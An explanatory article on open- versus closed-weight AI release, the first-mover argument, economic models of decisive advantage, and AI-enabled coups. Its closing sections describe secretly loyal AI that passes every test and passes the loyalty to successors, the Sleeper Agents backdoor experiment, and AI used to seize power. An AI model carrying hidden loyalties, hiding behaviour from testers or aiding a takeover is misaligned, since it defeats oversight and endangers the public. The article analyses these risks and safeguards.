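# Open or closed development of advanced AI, and the first-mover argument for regulating powerful models

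## Open and closed AI models, and the argument about who gets there first

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much of each model to give away. Some let anyone download the model and run it. Others keep it on their own computers and sell access, or use it only themselves. The choice affects prices, research and security. Since 2015 it has also been part of a larger dispute about superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. According to the first-mover argument, whoever first holds such a system and keeps it private could gain lasting power over everyone else. Some people conclude that developers should release superintelligent systems openly, under government oversight. Others agree that the danger is real but want governments to regulate the private holder instead. Critics of open release add that it would spread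 dangerous abilities that no government could take back.

### What a developer can share or withhold

A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and they can be stored as one very large file. The model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has 816 billion weights, and the file fits into the memory of two linked Apple desktop computers.

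Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer. They can also train it further on their own examples, which changes how it behaves, including which requests it refuses. A customer of a closed model instead sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the developer can log the traffic, block a request, alter the model or close the account.

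A developer can decide separately whether to release a model's weights, its training code, its training data, the methods behind it (which researchers usually describe in papers), techniques for testing it and making it safe, and the company's own plans and forecasts. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) made this point early, distinguishing technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. It cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that openness about strategy is probably good at any time, while openness about technique helps at first but may later worsen a race. The essay also proposed that a laboratory publish the code that defines a system's aims, so that the public could check it, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving them. This split is harder to apply to today's language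 models, because their aims and abilities are in the same weights.

The term "open source" causes confusion when applied to AI. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. A model meets it only if the developer releases the weights, the code and enough information about the data for others to build something substantially similar, all under a free licence. Many models that companies call open-source don't meet this definition but are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the weights, whether or not the data and code are public.

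Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, meets the stricter standard. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, listed it in November 2025 as fully open to date, though the Olmo models were mostly small. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is far larger, at 2.8 trillion weights. It is an open-weight model, which means outsiders can run and change it but do not get what they would need to rebuild it. Muse Spark Open is also open-weight, but Meta wrote its own licence for it, which limits commercial use. Muse Wonder, which Meta described in October 2026 as its most capable series, is closed. Customers reach it through a paid interface and a coding product, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026).

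Some models reach customers late or never. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release a model of that ability for many months. The public knew about the model because OpenAI chose to announce it. The first-mover argument is mainly about models like this, which one company can use and nobody outside it can examine.

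### The argument in five premises

People who make the argument rarely set out all of it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave a version when they founded OpenAI in 2015. Altman wanted AI in everyone's hands and not in those of a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". Musk reasoned, in a remark that appears in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, that if everyone has AI powers then no small group can have an AI superpower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued along the same lines in a 2026 essay, calling a balance of power "the foundation of safety", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. Written out in full, with the government oversight that some supporters add, the argument has five premises:

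1. One developer may reach superintelligence clearly before anyone else.
2. That developer can turn the lead into lasting power.
3. A private holder of such a system answers to nobody.
4. Open release ends the exclusive hold, because others can then run the same system.
5. Government oversight can contain the harms that release makes possible.

The conclusion is that superintelligent systems should be open, with governments supervising how people use them.

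Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger, and premises 4 and 5 concern the remedy, so someone can accept the first three and still want a different remedy. If the danger is that a private holder answers to nobody, a government can license the company, inspect it, forbid certain uses or break it up, without requiring anyone to publish the weights. Regulation in this form replaces premises 4 and 5 with the single claim that a government can find out what the holder has and make it obey.

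Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2015, relied on this claim. Alexander expected a government to act once it noticed a company with, say, a quarter of the government's power. He thought a company could escape this only if its AI grew strong enough to defeat the American military before the government could respond. But if AI can advance that fast and still obey its user, he argued, then malicious users are also a real threat, and publishing the research would arm them.

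Regulation and open release each leave a danger that supporters of the other fear. Regulation keeps the system with one company and gives the state some control over it, which will not reassure people who, like Zuckerberg, count governments among the dangerous holders. Release removes the single holder, but it then needs a state that can supervise everyone who has downloaded the model, and a state able to do that ought to find one company easier to supervise. Supporters of release answer that a single very powerful company may come to control its own regulator, a failure known as regulatory capture.

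### OpenAI's promise and its retreat

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Altman and other backers. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy posted the same day, ends that phrase with "as is possible safely". The word "safely" does not appear in the sentence on OpenAI's current page.

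Altman went further than the announcement in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, parts of which Slate Star Codex reprinted. Altman expected OpenAI's work to eventually surpass human intelligence, and said that it would be open source and usable by everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, much as the mass of decent people restrains criminals now. The 2015 version of the argument therefore had no regulator, and relied on other users of AI to do what premise 5 assigns to governments.

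Alexander's essay came out within a week and argued mainly that openness would help careless developers overtake careful ones. A team that tests its system for years will lose an even race to one that wants only to finish first, so its best hope is to be well ahead. If it publishes what it knows, it gives up that lead, and the least careful developer in the world sets the pace for everybody. Alexander thought this would matter most in a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability within weeks or months, when nobody would have time to correct a mistake. He also complained that both sides talked about who would "use" a superintelligence as though controlling one were a solved problem. He allowed that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would stop a sole owner from gathering too much power.

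Krakovna argued in 2016 that publishing all the code of a human-level system before anyone had tested and safeguarded it would be extremely unsafe. She thought complete secrecy was a bad idea too, partly because outsiders could then never check what goals the system was built to pursue.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, shared the worry about a hard takeoff. In a message that Willison (2024) quoted, he wrote that it would make sense for the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and thought the company did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right policy in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

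OpenAI became less open. In 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious use, but released it later that year. It never published the weights of GPT-3, released in 2020, and sold access to it and to the models behind ChatGPT. In August 2025 it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed.

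Alexander is now neutral. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explained that the early critics had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them become a leading laboratory. They did not yet know how much computing power training would take. He now thinks people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it, which he finds less frightening.

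### Who holds which position in 2026

Kimi K3 brought the dispute to Washington. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities.

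On 24 July a group of companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About 25 companies signed it at first, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX, Palantir and the chip maker Nvidia. Google and OpenAI did not sign initially but joined over the first weekend.

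The signers argue that open weights let firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answer that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, to widen access to computing power, and to treat ordinary distillation as legitimate while pursuing unlawful copying through narrower rules. These arguments concern the present economy more than superintelligence, but the signers' objection to leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" is a milder form of the first-mover worry.

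Many of the signatories would also profit from wider use of open-weight models. Shepard (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that it could raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. Nvidia has committed $26 billion to its own open models, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers on which customers run downloaded models. Smaller software companies on the list get a cheaper component for their products. Google and OpenAI have a less obvious interest, since both depend on selling closed models, but by signing they avoided the criticism directed at the one leading American laboratory that refused.

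That laboratory was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His chief fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. This is also a first-mover argument, with a state as the first mover. Amodei's second fear is that models will be misused in cyber and biological attacks, or will not act as their developers intend. Here he thinks open-weight models may carry more risk, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them.

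Anthropic makes three demands:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- It should crack down on distillation on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei agrees with the signers that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejects their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers.

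Anthropic sells closed models, and each of its demands could slow down a competitor. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was ever the aim. The Axios article *Anthropic's lonely island* put the company's valuation at $965 billion in May 2026, shortly before a planned stock market listing. It also reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the American aviation authority to screen advanced models before release. This proposal resembles the remedy of regulating the holder, but would also cover open developers.

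A company's view on openness does not determine its view on how fast AI should develop. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that on 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a petition asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, whose company had just signed the letter on open weights.

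Meta has changed course more than once. It built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it opened because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025). Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary model in April 2026 and promised open models later (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Muse Spark was still closed in July, when Zuckerberg warned in the *Financial Times* against concentrating AI in a few hands. He also raised the prospect of regulatory capture in connection with a White House plan for voluntary testing before release.

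Zuckerberg published his long essay on 10 August. He told Axios that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). He opposed any policy that would delay American releases, even by a month. As a lighter approach to security, he suggested giving the government early access to the most powerful models and providing engineers to help it find and patch weaknesses, PYMNTS reported in *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*.

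Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, as it had promised. It still sells access to the stronger Muse Wonder without publishing that model's weights. This suits the company commercially, because a free model can draw developers away from its rivals while Meta keeps charging for its best one.

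## How an early lead in AI could become lasting dominance

The fear that one developer might get far ahead and stay there owes most to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calls that position a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its lead in technology and other strengths is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a cautious actor might have the advantage and never use it.

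Most leads in technology fade as rivals hire the engineers, take the product apart or work out the idea for themselves. Bostrom thought AI might be different because an AI system that is good at AI research can help build a better one, which does the research better still. If each round goes faster than the last, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous difference in ability. People in the field call this process recursive self-improvement, and its most extreme form an intelligence explosion. Premises 1 and 2 of the first-mover argument depend on this process, since it would put one developer far ahead of the others and give it the means to stay there.

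A team would need a very large jump in productivity to dominate the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave rough figures in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would produce a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource. He thought this unlikely, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

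Grace also argued that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, its improvements come mainly from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project would then have little chance to get far ahead before its own AI took over much of its research.

One reader in the group cited Cortés and Pizarro as precedents, since each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and local allies contributed much to these conquests. The first reader also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace found American domination plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a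 small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done the same. Her objection counts against the version of the argument in which a company is the first to have powerful AI.

### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, succeed at research tasks. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

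These rates do not measure how much faster the research itself is going. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Staff said that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind the newest models, although one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. The article also reports a more direct measure, OpenAI's internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. If the two figures are comparable, progress has sped up by about a sixth.

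The gain may be modest partly because research has many stages, and a slow one holds up the rest. If agents did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects similar bottlenecks. Tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and a shortage of computing power could become the next limit.

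When Google DeepMind assessed its newest model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it found no significant speed-up in its research as a whole. The ixbt.com article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes. An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

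Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, described it differently in the same week, saying that the company was getting on the track of recursive self-improvement. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected the full process to begin within 3 to 12 months.

So the feedback exists, but in late 2026 it was still weak. Even strong feedback would not be enough for premise 1 unless one developer benefited from it much more than its rivals did. If every leading laboratory speeds up by the same factor, their order stays the same.

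### Growth that favours the largest economy

A lead in AI might also become dominance through economic growth alone, without an intelligence explosion or a war. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explored this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He called the piece speculative and held its conclusions tentatively.

Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. If two countries grow at the same rate, an economy eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. Davidson expects this constant rate to end once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

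He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time that has passed, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. On this curve the growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take k = 0.01, a leader that starts with an output of 2 and a follower that starts with 1:

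| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The leader's advantage grows slowly for decades and then very quickly. At t = 50 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so by then it no longer describes anything real. The lead can become overwhelming only if growth keeps accelerating until output doubles every couple of years or faster. Davidson thinks advanced technology could eventually allow output to double within weeks.

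The example treats each country as isolated, but trade changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew alone while everyone else traded, the others would act as one economy three times its size and would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75, and the United States would produce a little over 70% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

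But no country makes everything it needs. The machines that print advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out how to build them itself. Davidson does not think this defeats the argument. Suppose a break in trade cut every country's output to a third. A country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and at such high growth rates it might make up the loss quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

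Potential members of a dominant bloc might prefer that nobody form one, because some members could later turn on the rest. If 51 of 100 equal parties can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their 25 partners. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from splitting away.

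### Copying, and whether it can keep up

Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers, the hardest objection to answer. Followers can copy what leaders had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek recently built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even the published graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation.

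Trade would also spread the technology to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most from a powerful AI by selling its advice abroad. Davidson imagines an American system that teaches workers in a German factory to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they build, would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies want to make, at a cost to the American economy.

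Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the leading country might also try to outgrow the rest of the world.

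Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that copying might be too slow even if nobody made a special effort to stop it. He assumed that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He believed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Those 30 years of change would take three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma counts this among the arguments that a decisive advantage needs no sudden jump.

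Leaks and spying, however, depend on people. A spy still needs years to rise through an organisation, and engineers need time to understand what the spy has stolen. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo therefore expected secrets to last about as long as they do now, but he expected each month of secrecy to be worth far more.

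Kokotajlo later acknowledged a big mistake in this original version, and it has other weak points. One is that a lead measured in months shrinks if followers speed up too. A rival that is a year behind at today's pace would need only about five weeks to reach the leader's earlier position once it had tools that made its research ten times faster. The leader will have advanced further by then, but to have a lasting advantage it has to keep both its tools and its results from spreading.

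Copying also no longer depends on how fast people work. A thief who takes a model's weights has the finished system at once, and distillation needs little human effort. Kimi K3 is close to the best American models, which is evidence against the idea that followers fall further behind each year.

A developer that keeps its best system to itself also gives up sales, and rivals that sell theirs can spend the income on chips. Kokotajlo expected investors or governments to support a secretive project for several years, as Google's parent company did for the loss-making DeepMind. A developer can also sell its system's answers while hiding its methods, but rivals may then train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation.

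A short lead could still matter if the leader used it to get something that lasts. Davidson's most extreme example is space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country that was briefly far ahead could claim much of the rest before others could. It would still hold those resources after its technology eventually spread. It isn't clear whether a country with 60% of the world economy could claim nearly all of these resources or only about 60%. In the second case, space would only make the country's existing dominance permanent.

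### RAND's model of two competing blocs

Whether an early lead lasts depends on the relative strength of diffusion and feedback, which Sytsma compares using a mathematical model. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any productive work a person can. He says one side has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

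The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and follows three gaps between them: x for the quality of their technology, z for how widely they use AI, and h for the hardware to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the blocs are level, and each time the number doubles, the ratio between them is squared, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. The gaps change over time as follows:

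- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)
- Use: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term counts only if z is larger than h
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h, where y is the income gap

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a set number of months. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means the follower catches up through copying and competition. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means better technology directly speeds up the search for still better technology, as in an intelligence explosion.

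The remaining terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Developers learn from wider use and improve the technology (β), and better technology leads to wider use (ρ). Extra income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware holds back use (τ). In the simplest case, where money for investment moves quickly and costs both blocs the same, the income gap y is the sum of the technology gap and the gap in actual use.

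Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. The technology and use gaps then close only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

If either condition fails, even a small lead grows. In the second condition, the left side represents catching up, and the right side represents the loop between use and improvement. If the loop is stronger, the leader can pull away even while its technology spreads to the follower.

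Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show the difference. In the "scaling wall" case, AI progress stalls. All three λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The catching-up side comes to 0.0625 and the loop to only 0.005, so the blocs return to parity. In the "development flywheel" case, the λ values are −0.2, so gaps left alone would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the loop comes to 0.81, against 0.04 for catching up. The leader's income quickly pulls ahead, even though its AI is no more productive per unit than a human worker and does not directly improve itself.

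A shortage of chips slows the flywheel but does not stop it. When hardware is the limit and investment moves quickly, the leader can still pull away if β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). The flywheel case meets this condition, since μ is 0.1 and the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02. With these parameters, the logarithmic gap would eventually double about once a year if hardware were plentiful, and about every four and a half years if it were scarce. The shortage also helps the leader in one way, because the richer bloc can afford to build more.

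### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He tried head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with both fast and slow investment. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

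| Head start | Runs with a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs with a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, the gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs, or just over half. In about a fifth of runs, the model was stable and early leads faded, whatever the length of the head start. In the remaining runs, roughly 28%, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed whether a lead grew or faded.

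These shares depend heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for λx, so they should not be read as odds. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs had a positive value, which assumes that better technology speeds up its own improvement. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme gaps. That works out to a 100-fold gap in about 78% of the runs with a positive λx, compared with about 5% of the others. Of the other 82 extreme gaps, 80 came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware and two from the flywheel alone.

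The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma took a published estimate that automated research could make software progress three to six times faster, and used four. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others copy it. If the leader kept only an eighth, the limit would be about 0.26. The gains that OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured in 2026 were far below a factor of four, although their indexes measure something different.

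Sytsma also tested ways a follower could respond to the leader. In the main test, the follower acted once the leader's income reached five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on advanced chips and steps to slow the leader's building of new capacity. Another, "ecosystem containment", represents shared standards, purchasing rules and similar measures that keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

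Where λx was positive, the interventions rarely prevented a 100-fold gap. Even strong denial did so in only 11.5% of cases, and strong containment in 0.8%. Where λx was negative, weak denial prevented the gap in about 30% of cases, medium denial in 67.5% and strong denial in nearly 93%, while containment prevented it in at most 19%. The figures for negative λx come from only about 80 runs.

Acting earlier helped most where λx was positive. In those cases, strong denial prevented the gap about a quarter of the time if it began early, and this share fell quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's response may matter more than its strength. His results support this less where λx was negative, because strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, and the strength of denial made a large difference.

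When λx was positive, the measures he tried also failed partly because they were too small. Strong denial lowered λx by only 0.06, while most of the positive values in his range were far higher. A policy that slowed the leader's research more might do better, but he did not simulate one.

Some of the model's assumptions favour dominance. In the model, AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a leader never runs short of workers or of skills that only people have. Sytsma also worked out a version in which the replacement is imperfect. As long as people remain important to production, this weakens the effects that come from using AI, but it does not rule out a decisive advantage. The model's follower also doesn't try harder to catch up as the gap widens. If it did, Sytsma notes, fewer leads would grow, and a gap that would otherwise grow without limit could end up very large but limited. The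 model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods.

The model also leaves out misuse, accidents and loss of control. It assumes that every AGI system does what its operator wants, so a leader that hurries never suffers from a mistake. A large income gap is also not the same as world domination in Bostrom's sense. Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer bloc could force others to obey, since that depends on institutions, military deterrence and political choices.

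### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Sytsma's blocs have their own economies, savings and industries, but the first-mover argument is often about a private company. Davidson considers that case in an appendix to the Forethought essay and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

A company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might automate its own research before anyone else, gain a temporary lead, and protect that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, measured by quality as well as quantity.

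A company with an early lead in AI would still need factories, machines and raw materials, most of which other people own. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. The company could not buy that much even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would have to build machines that build more machines, and finish before a competitor ended its monopoly.

Suppose the company started with $1 trillion of such machines and they doubled every month. After nine months, when its time ran out, it would have $512 trillion of them, more than the rest of the world has now. But Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate nine doublings would take nine years, so he thought the company probably wouldn't get there in time. He later wrote that he should have considered the more capable AI that would exist just after an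 intelligence explosion in software. With its help, he thinks, machines might multiply fast enough.

A company can act as a single unit and refuse deals that would spread its technology more easily than a country can. But a company is also subject to a government. Throughout the monopoly and the building that followed, it would have to fight off competition law and persuade officials that interference would harm the economy. The government would have strong national security reasons to step in, because the company could use its new factories to make weapons.

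## What a company or a government could do with a system nobody else has

A government would have good reason to stop a company that was using an AI monopoly to build an army. According to premise 3 of the first-mover argument, the government would fail, because a private holder of superintelligence answers to nobody. Governments have always had one advantage over such companies, because company heads, like heads of state, need other people to carry out their orders.

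A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to hold the capital, officials to keep collecting taxes and engineers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to act, and enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law within hours. Company heads face refusals too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it.

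*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders' need for human supporters limits their power, and that AI could remove this limit. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader needs few human supporters, and perhaps none. The report identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties built into AI, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

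### AI that obeys the person at the top

A head of state could demand that military AI put the leader's commands first, perhaps on the grounds that war leaves no time for debate. Drones and robots would then carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse. AI in the civil service could help the leader watch opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda. Strikes would lose much of their force, because AI workers could keep the country running.

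A company head could replace employees with AI in the same way, and would then have no staff who might object or alert the press. This would give them full control of the company but not an army, so loyal AI workers are more dangerous in the hands of a head of state.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to set rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to include those rules in their contracts with governments. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power.

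All of this depends on AI that can replace people almost completely. OpenAI's agents still fail at many short research tasks, so no leader can do without staff yet. But some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other forces did not intervene, so a leader might need only some units of obedient machines.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

AI that was openly loyal to the head of a company would at least alert other people to the danger. The head might instead tell the company's AI researchers to train the next model to be secretly loyal. That model would behave well in every test and later train its successors to have the same loyalty. If the armed forces eventually bought a descendant of that model to use as soldiers, those soldiers would serve the head of the company.

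A head of state or a foreign spy could also try to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but Davidson and his co-authors think leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk because they control the training. A company can run thousands of copies of a single model, so one act of tampering could affect them all.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some experimental evidence that planted behaviour can survive safety training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard methods of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But the trigger was simple, and people would have many more chances to detect a model that had to pursue a secret plan for years.

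Under the proposed safeguard, independent auditors would examine the model, its training data and its training code. The company would also need security strong enough to stop its own senior executives from tampering with a model, and AI research systems that refuse to build a hidden loyalty into one.

### Sole access to the strongest systems

A company head with sole access to superintelligence could run millions of copies at once to design weapons, plan a campaign, write persuasive messages, or hack into a state's existing military robots. A head of state, who already has legal authority and an army, could use the same system to find weak points in the constitution and outmanoeuvre opponents. Sole access would also make the other two dangers worse, because whoever had it could plant loyalties too subtle for anyone with weaker AI to detect.

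Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers give several independent groups access to their strongest systems and tell outsiders what those systems can do and how they use their chips. They also recommend that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid merging the leading laboratories into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

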